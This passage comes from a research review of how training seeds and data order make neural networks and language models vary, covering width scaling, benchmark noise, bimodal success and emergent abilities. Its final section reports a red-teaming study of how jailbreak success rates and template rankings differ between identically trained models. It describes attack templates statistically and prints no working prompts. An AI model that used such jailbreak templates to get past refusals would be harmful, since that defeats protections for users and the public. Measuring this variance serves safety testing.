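| Share of answers on which two runs disagree | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of test accuracy from these flips | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The 1/N result assumes that developers scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that wide networks still learn new internal features (the "mean field" or μP scaling). It also assumes that only the starting weights vary between runs, while the data stay the same. The derivation is a physics-style argument rather than a formal proof, and it keeps only the leading term in 1/N. That term is a good approximation only when the width N is large compared with the number of training examples P. In a simple two-layer model,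 the variance of the training error grows as P/N, and the approximation fails when P approaches N. Language models have widths in the thousands but train on billions of tokens.

The rule works well in small experiments. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 two-layer networks on a single example and found the predicted 1/N scaling in every quantity they tracked. They then trained eight deeper image classifiers at each of several widths. The wider networks varied more at equal training time because they learned faster, and varied less only at equal training accuracy. A forecaster who compares small and large models after the same number of steps could therefore be wrong even about whether larger models vary more or less.

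*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tested larger networks, including transformers (the design behind current language models) trained on Wikipedia text. The variance due to starting weights fell in inverse proportion to width, and averaging the outputs of several networks removed it. But averaging many narrow networks still gave worse results than using one wide network. Most of the harm from narrowness came from a shift in the average result, which changing the seed could not fix.

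Late in training, the loss on harder tasks approached its wide-network limit at a rate that differed from 1/N and depended on the task. That rate reflects both the shift in the average and the variance, so it does not give an exponent for the variance alone. Vyas and colleagues also trained all widths for the same amount of time, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer. The width needed to approach the limit grew with training time.

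The theory also leaves out the order of the training data, though this may matter little for the size of the spread. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to rule out independence, but other evidence also suggests that training magnifies any small disturbance until the runs are about equally far apart. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), even repeating a pretraining run with its original seed gives models almost as different as a new seed does, because processors don't perform the arithmetic identically each time.

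### Do larger language models vary less?

The most direct evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). They trained 45 new language models and added five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed set both the starting weights and the makeup of the training batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent across seeds of the same size.

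The exceptions were two of the ten largest models. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy fell more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. The 1/N rule describes small fluctuations around one typical outcome, so it can't predict failures like these. In the extreme case, outcomes form two separate clusters, and a single standard deviation describes neither.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured a subtler kind of spread in the same collection. They compared the probabilities that five models of each size gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

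KL(p, p′) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/p′(s)),

where p and p′ are the probabilities from two models and the sum runs over all tokens s. It is zero when the models agree completely. For small differences it is roughly half the variance of the difference in log-probabilities, so the theory predicts that it should halve when the width doubles.

Models that differed only in their seed started out nearly uniform and then grew more alike until about step 256, as they all learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart, because each began to use context in its own way. The larger models then slowly converged again, at a rate that increased with model size. The smallest models never reconverged, and ended about as far apart as they had begun. Loss fell almost steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed these changes.

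These results agree with the theory on the direction of the trend, but the 1/N approximation appears not to apply to the smallest models. There is less evidence on how fast the spread shrinks. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports the standard deviation over three seeds for models trained on random selections from two datasets. It was 0.41 and 0.56 points at 1.34 billion parameters, and 0.09 and 0.03 points at 3.33 billion. With the two datasets pooled, the spread shrank by a factor of about 7 (95% interval 2.4 to 23). In theory, it should shrink by a factor of only 1.3 for the models' predictions, and by less for accuracy.

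Part of that gap may reflect which sources of randomness the experiment happened to capture. For one of the larger models, keeping the training seed fixed and drawing a different random selection of documents gave a standard deviation of 0.45 points, five times the spread from changing only the training seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a three-billion-parameter model had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The same runs' scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points.

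How much the variation between seeds shrinks in larger models also depends on whether it is measured in absolute terms or relative to the loss. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes training several sizes of BERT on chemical structures, with five seeds each. From the tiny version to the standard one, the 95% interval for the average validation loss narrowed from ±0.0053 to ±0.0011. But the loss itself fell by 71%, so as a share of the loss the interval narrowed only from 1.1% to 0.8%.

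### Ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. The table gives the standard deviation between runs, averaged over 21 checkpoints. The last column gives the standard error from the limited number of questions, calculated from the paper's 95% margins.

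| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| MMLU (choose a letter) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU (complete the text) | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
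| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

Most of these spreads are under one point, and the largest belong to the two benchmarks with the fewest questions. Question format also affects the spread, which on MMLU was less than half as large when the models picked the best-fitting answer text instead of a letter. The models were still guessing on the letter version at the end of training, and a run that happens to favor one letter gains or loses on many questions at once.

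Madaan and colleagues also scored the models on the probability they gave to an answer, which doesn't jump when two options are nearly tied. On ARC Challenge, the average was 46 times the standard deviation for accuracy and 382 times for probability. These ratios exaggerate the benefit of using probability because they leave out signal, the gap between good and bad models. The spread between seeds stayed roughly constant as scores rose during training, which supports a simple forecast that it will not change with longer training.

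Other teams have found larger differences at smaller scales. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly even with a fixed data order, although accuracy on HellaSwag was again relatively stable.

### Separating real differences from test noise

Test noise accounts for some of the spread in any such table. If a model would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, its score on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points.

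Two runs usually take the same test, so an unusually easy or hard set of questions affects both. Their scores can still differ by chance, because each run gets slightly different questions right. Suppose every run gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right and another 200 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. The runs are then equally good, with an expected score of 70%, but their scores on this test have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.7 percentage points.

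*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, by Keller Jordan, turns this reasoning into a correction. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get question i wrong, and errors on different questions are independent, the variance between runs on a test of n questions is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Subtracting this from the observed variance and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

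Jordan applied the correction to image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after training each configuration 60,000 times. With long training, the standard deviation across runs was 0.149 percentage points for test-set accuracy and 0.033 for true accuracy. Errors on different images were almost independent. For example, one image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the errors were fully independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

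When Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average run on the other half by only 0.02 points. This suggests that most variation between seeds is harmless, since a developer gains almost nothing by picking the best of many runs and loses almost nothing by getting an unlucky score.

The conclusion depends on long, stable training. With 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation in true accuracy was about 16 times as large, at 0.52 points. For a similar network trained on a larger image collection, the variance was at least six times as large on images unlike the training data as on ordinary ones. Language models may be closer to these exceptions than to the main result, because they typically see most of their data once and their users often ask for things that differ from the training text.

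Measurements on language models support that suspicion. For a given average accuracy, independent flips cannot raise the standard deviation between runs above the standard error from test size, because εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) averages at most p(1 − p). On BIG-Bench Hard, Madaan's runs had a standard deviation of 0.87 points, above the limit of 0.55. If ten runs give a fair estimate, true accuracy must therefore have varied with a standard deviation of roughly √(0.87² − 0.55²), or 0.7 points. For benchmarks below the limit, such as HellaSwag, the results for each question are needed to tell whether true accuracy varied.

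For the PolyPythias runs, Van der Wal and colleagues rescaled the scores on four tests so that each had a variance of 1 across the ten seeds, then averaged each run's four scores. If a run's scores on the four tests were independent, the average would have a variance of about 0.25. The actual variance was between 0.58 and 0.84 at the four smaller model sizes and 0.98 at the largest, where the two failed runs account for most of it. Runs that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so some runs did produce better models.

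Fine-tuning can produce even larger real differences. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run moved scores on a 1,000-question benchmark by about twice the usual margin of error for a test that size. Flips alone cannot explain a spread above that margin.

### Stable scores can hide unstable answers

Even when true accuracy barely varies, individual answers do. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

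κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much each run's multiple-choice answers agree with those of one reference run of the same size, after correcting for chance. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training, when the models tended to make the same mistakes, then settled near 0.5. With four answer options used equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

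Scores can be stable despite this much disagreement. If one run is right and the other wrong on a share d of n questions, and the flips are independent, the standard deviation of their scores is √(d/(2n)). Even at d's largest possible value, 37.5%, that is only 1.4 points on 1,000 questions. Lengthening the benchmark to 10,000 questions reduces it to 0.4 points but makes no single answer more predictable, and the runs still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

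For comparison, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that different models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. The PolyPythias models are much weaker, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but models trained with the same recipe can clearly still give different answers.

Jordan's argument that the variation is harmless therefore holds for someone who cares about the average over many ordinary questions, but not for someone who relies on one particular answer, such as a dose calculation or the refusal of one dangerous request. A developer who retrains a model and gets the same score may have fixed some old mistakes and introduced as many new ones.

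Models trained with different seeds also disagree most where training data are sparse. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models converged on common words and on function words such as "the", but stayed far apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent words, they ended training further apart than they started. Models may also disagree more on unusual requests, although these experiments did not test that directly.

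### Forecasting the variance itself

Few researchers have tried to fit a scaling law to variance. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, did so for small networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which predicted quantities such as the motion of a robot arm or the demand for rental bikes. They varied the number of training examples n from 10 to 2,000. At each size they trained 50 times, drawing new training examples each time, so their variance includes luck in the data as well as in the seed. The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a penalty for the distance between a predicted range of outcomes and the actual outcome. They then fitted the power law

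Var(CRPS) ≈ C·n^(−α).

The law fitted well for networks that estimate their uncertainty by randomly switching off neurons (MC dropout), with an R² between 0.89 and 0.996 on all six datasets. It fitted poorly for many networks that learn to output their own uncertainty directly. On the robot-arm data, R² was 0.16 for a single such network and 0.34 for groups of five. Their variance fell at first, rose to a sharp peak at 500 examples, and had dropped sharply by 1,000. At the peak, a single run had a 14% chance of scoring within 10% of the average.

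The published means and standard deviations allow a simple transfer test, which a good fit alone does not provide. The table shows what happens when straight lines fitted on logarithmic scales to the robot-arm results for 10, 20, 30 and 50 examples are extended to 500.

| Method | Average: forecast | Average: actual | Standard deviation: forecast | Standard deviation: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
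| MC dropout | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Learned uncertainty, single network | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.026 | 0.34 |

For MC dropout, the forecast of the spread was correct to within rounding and more accurate than the forecast of the average. For the network with learned uncertainty, the forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.4 for the average and 13 for the spread. Results at the four small sizes showed no sign of the peak.

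The peak came from the usual training objective, which penalizes a bad prediction less when the network also predicts high uncertainty. This weakens the pressure to correct the prediction. When Zhan and colleagues changed the objective to limit this effect, R² rose from 0.16 to 0.95. They found no peaks in four classification tasks, where the objective doesn't have this effect. These networks are tiny, and the experiment varied the amount of data rather than the size of the model. Still, the results show that a power law for variance can work well for one training method and fail badly for another on the same data.

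Even when developers can't forecast the spread, they might be able to spot a bad run early. Van der Wal and colleagues tried this by tracking statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, and using a statistical model to divide each run into five phases. The two failed runs departed from the usual sequence of phases long before their scores dropped. Phases learned from models with 31 million to 160 million parameters also worked on the largest models, where the time each run spent in each phase explained at least 96% of the variation in final accuracy.

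That figure rests on ten runs, and the two failures account for most of the variation. With four free coefficients, a regression on ten runs would explain about 44% of the variation in pure noise. When van der Wal and colleagues applied the method within each of the smaller sizes, where no run had failed, it explained between 3% and 75%. The method can identify a failed run, but there is little evidence that it can rank ordinary ones. Reliable predictions also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which point a developer has used 84% of the compute.

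## When identical training runs split into successes and failures

Suppose half the runs of one training recipe score 20 on a test and the other half score 80. The average is 50, a score that no run gets. The 1/N rule for wide networks doesn't cover bimodal outcomes like these, and ten runs per size, as in PolyPythias, are too few to show the shape of such a distribution.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size to see the full distribution of results. On some tasks, each run either learned a skill or failed to, and the share that succeeded usually changed gradually with size, even where single runs seemed to show a sudden jump.

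### Hundreds of runs on addition and counting

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on two tasks with simple rules and tested whether they could apply the rules to longer problems than those in training. In the addition task, training examples had lengths of up to 35 and test examples had a length of 40. In the counting task, which involves listing every number between two given numbers, training lengths went up to 30 and the test length was 60. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right. At each model size, the team trained 200 models for addition and 250 for counting, each with a different random seed. They varied size by changing either the number of layers or the width, measured in attention heads per layer. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step.

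None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. Successful runs first appeared at two heads per layer in models with six layers, and at three layers in models with eight heads per layer. From those sizes up, scores at many sizes fell into a high cluster and a low cluster. Some addition runs still failed at the largest sizes, but in the counting task the low cluster eventually disappeared.

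Developers usually train one model at each size, so each point on a curve of score against size is a single draw from the scores that different seeds could produce. On the counting task, the curve leapt suddenly with one seed and was nearly straight with another, although the data and settings were the same. A leap occurs when one model lands in the low-scoring cluster and the next size up lands in the high-scoring one.

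### How much variance a split adds

Let q be the probability that a run succeeds, and D the gap between the average scores of the two clusters. The law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = q(1 − q)D² + qσ₁² + (1 − q)σ₀²,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations within the high and low clusters. When the clusters are tight, the first term dominates and the standard deviation is close to D√(q(1 − q)). The table shows the result for a gap of 60 points when failed runs average 20.

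| Success probability | Mean | Standard deviation from the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 74 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 79.4 | 6 |

A recipe that fails nine times in ten has the same standard deviation as one that succeeds nine times in ten, so a forecast of the standard deviation has to come with a forecast of q. The standard deviation rises until half of the runs succeed, then falls. A forecaster who measures it only at sizes where most runs fail will see it growing, and may predict further growth just as it is about to shrink.

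A few runs can easily fail to show the split. If each run has a 90% chance of success, three runs have a 73% chance of all succeeding, which would make the recipe look stable. Even ten runs have a 35% chance of all succeeding.

### Relearning a multiple-choice exam

Pretraining a large language model dozens of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from an existing one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different resets for each mixture.

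| MMLU share of the training data | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or higher |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model near 0% is failing to produce valid answers. The successful and failed runs therefore differ mostly in whether they relearned the answer format. Using that format is a narrower skill than the knowledge MMLU is meant to test, and the extra training only partly restored that knowledge.

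A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not split at the 10% share, where all its runs scored around 25% or higher. It did split when the share was smaller, so a larger model seems to need less relevant data to learn the format reliably. However, the larger model made five passes through its training data and the smaller one made only two, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

An all-or-nothing score could split a smooth range of ability into two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on MMLU, which changes continuously. At the 10% share, the smaller model's loss still had more than one peak (p < 0.001 in a test for a single peak), and the larger model's loss formed clusters that were not visible in its accuracy. The clusters on the addition task also remained when the team scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. But the loss on the training text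 had one smooth peak across the 80 runs and did not show the split.

Larger models sometimes vary more. In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences favored one or the other. When 90% of those other sentences favored the correct rule, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some scored 0%. The deeper models applied one rule consistently, but the seed influenced which one.

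### What changes gradually and what does not

On the addition task, the most common score jumped at one model size, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy grew gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. A forecaster could estimate both at several small sizes, extend the two trends, and combine them to predict the mean and standard deviation of a larger model's scores. Zhao and colleagues described the trends but didn't test such a forecast on a held-out size.

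Whether the mean or the spread would be easier to forecast this way depends on q. Suppose the gap is again 60 points and the forecast of q is somewhat too high.

| True q | Forecast q | Error in the mean | Error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 6 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 6 points | 6 points |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 2.4 points | 7 points |

The spread is much easier to forecast than the mean when about half of the runs succeed, but harder when failures are rare, as a developer hopes they will be before a release. Estimating q also takes many runs. If q is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 16 percentage points with ten runs and still 5.6 with 80.

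The method fails where the split begins. On the counting task, every one-layer model, whatever its width, handled sequences of the training length almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. With two layers, about 75% of runs succeeded. Every smaller model had a success rate of zero, so q had no trend to predict the change from. Zhao and colleagues interpret the onset as the minimum capacity for the skill. The onset often came at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded, although on the counting task both came with the second layer.

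The success probability q can also fall as models grow. When the team widened four-layer models on the counting task, average accuracy dropped before it recovered. Successful runs kept improving with width, and the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success. A forecast that assumes q always rises with size would have missed the dip.

### Why a skill appears at random times

A run that fails may simply not have learned the skill yet. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested saved checkpoints from the PolyPythias runs to see when each run learned a skill. In one test the model saw the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict the final 9. Other tests included continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient. They counted a skill as learned once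 the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

Models of the same size learned the repetition task at very different training steps, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

Random timing can explain why q changes gradually while each run changes suddenly. As a simple illustration, suppose that a run has the same small chance λ of acquiring the skill at every step. The probability that it has the skill after T steps is

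q = 1 − e^(−λT).

If half of the runs succeed, doubling λ raises the share to 75%, and doubling λ again raises the share to 94%. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that λ might grow with model size because each attention head may search for a useful pattern on its own, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one.

The probability of the correct token jumped between one checkpoint and the next, and attention patterns changed at the same time. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Afterwards, in the repetition task, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy.

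To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the team compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. They ran the same prompt through both, then replaced only one head's attention pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the later version. They repeated this for every head, then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right tokens.

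However, the two checkpoints are at most 1,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000. The experiment identifies what changed when the skill appeared, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change or produced it much earlier.

Artificial tasks gave stronger evidence that finding the pattern is the slow step. In one, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly each time attention heads began to focus on the right inputs for another output. The order in which the model learned the outputs varied with the seed. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged attention toward the correct inputs, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) had introduced this intervention and linked similar plateaus to attention in other algorithmic tasks. Longer inputs made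 the search harder. With 32 input bits, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless the pattern was extremely simple.

The average time at which a skill appears is more predictable than the time in any one run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is their length, the number of training updates before these heads appear is

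U = e^13.54 · B^(−0.47) · C^(−0.59).

The fit had an R² of 0.968, averaged over three seeds. Doubling the sequence length cuts the number of updates by about a third, but each update covers twice as many tokens, so the model needs about a third more text. This is consistent with longer inputs making the search harder.

Such formulas may hold only for one training method. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau on a small regression task grew as a power of the sequence length. The exponent was 1.07 with plain gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam, an optimizer that most language model developers use in some version. Doubling the sequence length would therefore make the plateau 2.1 times as long with gradient descent and 1.5 times as long with Adam.

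The order in which skills appear may be more general. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports a similar order across different families of models. A developer could use that order to predict what a model is likely to learn next, though not when a particular run will learn it.

### Emergence or mirage

These results bear on an older dispute about whether large models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored near zero on three-digit addition and similar arithmetic until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would fail too. Wei and colleagues concluded that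 further scaling might bring abilities nobody had foreseen.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens whose errors are independent, then

accuracy = p^L.

If a model has probability p of getting each token right, its accuracy on a five-token answer is 3% when p is 0.5, 33% when p is 0.8 and 77% when p is 0.95. Steady progress on each token looks like a sudden gain on whole answers. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also used larger tests to show that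 the small models' accuracy had been low but not zero, though they didn't claim that every sudden gain is an illusion.

Some leaps remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and found that it began to rise only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks that stay discontinuous, including modular arithmetic. It also criticizes the cutoff that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as a leap. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not qualify, because their emergence score would be 8.5 and the cutoff is 100.

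The experiments with many seeds weaken both positions. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters in a continuous loss. A pass mark cannot explain these clusters, so changing the metric will not always make single runs predictable. The size at which one published model gained an ability may also be weak evidence of the size the ability requires, because a smaller model might have learned it with a different seed.

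Some minimum capacity seems necessary, as the emergence view holds, because no one-layer model learned to count further than its training examples. But averages over many runs were often smooth, which fits the mirage view better. Neither Zhao nor Baherwani repeated the original tests on GPT-3 or LaMDA, so we can't tell from their results how many of the published leaps were real.

Baherwani and colleagues did observe sudden jumps within single runs, in the probability of the correct token rather than in a pass-or-fail score. But each jump was on a single prompt. When they tried several prompts of the same kind, a single run learned to solve them at different training steps. A benchmark averages over many such prompts, so its score can rise gradually even if the model learns each one abruptly.

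### Signs of splitting in larger models

These distributions come from toy tasks, partly reset networks that shared most of their starting weights, and language models with fewer than a billion parameters learning elementary skills. They don't show how often full-scale pretraining runs would split. Most other evidence comes from a handful of runs at a time.

Failed pretraining runs can also spread out rather than form a second cluster. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs on web text that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three had perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These failures were obvious from the loss, unlike those of the reset Qwen models.

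A fine-tuning run can fail at some things and not others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, two of three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. The third run got worse at logic and at following instructions, but all three reasoned in Greek every time, as intended. Three runs are too few to tell an occasional failure from an ordinary wide spread, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the scores was 2.3 to 27.7 points.

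Other small samples have the same problem. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes runs that collapsed when a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from another model's outputs, but three to six seeds per setup were too few to estimate how often this happens. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, saw a sharp split between successes and failures in a small equation-solving system after scaling the experiment up tenfold. Changing the curriculum seemed to reduce the failures, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

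Sahu and Pandey (2026) did enough runs in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* to compare their results with the variance formula. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites from screenshots, to correct its recurring mistakes. One of the harder corrections was getting the agent to click a jobs-site filter that it wrongly treated as already on. About 40% of the ten runs clustered around a success rate of 0.09 and 60% around 0.80. The formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) × 0.71 = 0.35, and the measured value was 0.36, so the split accounts for nearly all of the spread.

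The evidence for two clusters is only suggestive. A test for a single peak gave p = 0.07 with ten runs and p = 0.38 with five. An earlier draft by Sahu and Pandey concluded from a result of 0 out of 14 that training could not teach this click at all, but that run probably came from the low cluster.

Each of these runs used newly collected training examples, so they were not identical either. In a separate experiment on the same task, the choice of examples accounted for 48% of the variance and the training seed for at most 10%. Still, one configuration had a success rate of 0.05 the first time Sahu and Pandey trained it and 0.86 when they trained it again.

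A forecast of q for one model may not apply to another. A different agent with seven billion parameters learned the same click reliably. Sahu and Pandey think the larger agent's runs split because, before training, it clicked the right place in only 1.4% of sampled answers. If so, a developer could check for a low starting probability before training. But a low starting probability isn't enough to predict a split. The larger agent was initially even less likely to declare a task finished than to click the right place, and it learned to declare tasks finished in nearly every case.

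## How safety behavior varies between training runs

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the refusal. A tester who finds that 30% of a set of jailbreaks succeed has measured only one training run. A second run on the same data might have a different success rate, or the same rate with different jailbreaks succeeding. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, measures both kinds of change. The average success rate depends about equally on the data and on chance, but which jailbreaks succeed varies mainly because of chance in pretraining.

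### 150 models from 25 data recipes

The experiment starts from DataDecide, a public collection of language models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025. It covers 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing, filtering and mixing pretraining text. Each recipe has three models with one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds. Chang and colleagues ran the same safety post-training twice from each of these 75 models, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models.

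They then gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and sampled 20 answers to each, nearly ten million answers in all. Another AI model, the judge, classified each answer as a refusal or not. A jailbreak's success rate against a model is the share of the model's answers to it that are not refusals.

To compare two models, the team correlated their success rates across the prompts. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even identical models would have a correlation below 1. The team removed this sampling noise with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

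corrected correlation = r/√(ρ₁ρ₂).

Here r is the measured correlation. The reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how well each model's rates from one half of its answers agree with its rates from the other half, adjusted to the full 20 answers. For two models built on the same pretraining run, r was typically 0.930 and the reliabilities were about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.98.

### Which jailbreaks succeed

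| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The same order held in all 25 recipes.

Much of the remaining agreement is common to all the models, which tend to refuse the bluntest requests and give in to the strongest attacks. About 1,200 of the prompts combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates (reusable text placed around a request), so the team could estimate how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtract both effects. Models from the same pretraining run correlated more with each other than models from different runs did, and on these prompts the subtraction widened that gap from 0.210 to 0.525. The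 runs therefore differ largely in which pairings of template and request succeed.

The ranking of attack templates in one training run is a poor guide to their ranking in another, especially after a new pretraining run. The most successful template stayed the same in 67% of model pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, their order reversed 25.3% of the time after a new pretraining run, compared with 2.2% after a new post-training seed. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases after a new pretraining run.

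Retraining changes how attacks rank against each other, but strong attacks usually stay strong. The 10% of prompts that succeeded most often against one model succeeded only about 7% less often against a model from another run of the same training recipe.

The pattern of successes is distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues matched models by their success rates and found the right run among 75 every time. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found it 98% of the time. Matching a model to its data recipe was harder. With all the prompts, they identified the recipe of an unfamiliar run in 24 of 50 attempts, while guessing would get about two right.

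### How often they succeed

The average success rate across all prompts depends much more on the data. Chang and colleagues divided the variance of this average among the data recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training seed.

The correlations allow a similar division for the pattern of successes. Suppose each success rate is the sum of four independent parts, one common to all models, one from the recipe, one from the pretraining run and one from the post-training seed. The correlation between two models is then the share of variance that comes from the parts they share. The common part accounts for 0.779, the recipe for 0.811 − 0.779 = 0.032, the pretraining run for 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173, and the post-training seed for the remaining 0.016. Only the last three parts vary between models, so dividing each by their total of 0.221 gives the middle column below.

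| Source of difference | Which jailbreaks succeed | Average success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% (12–70%) |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% (16–59%) |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% (11–37%) |

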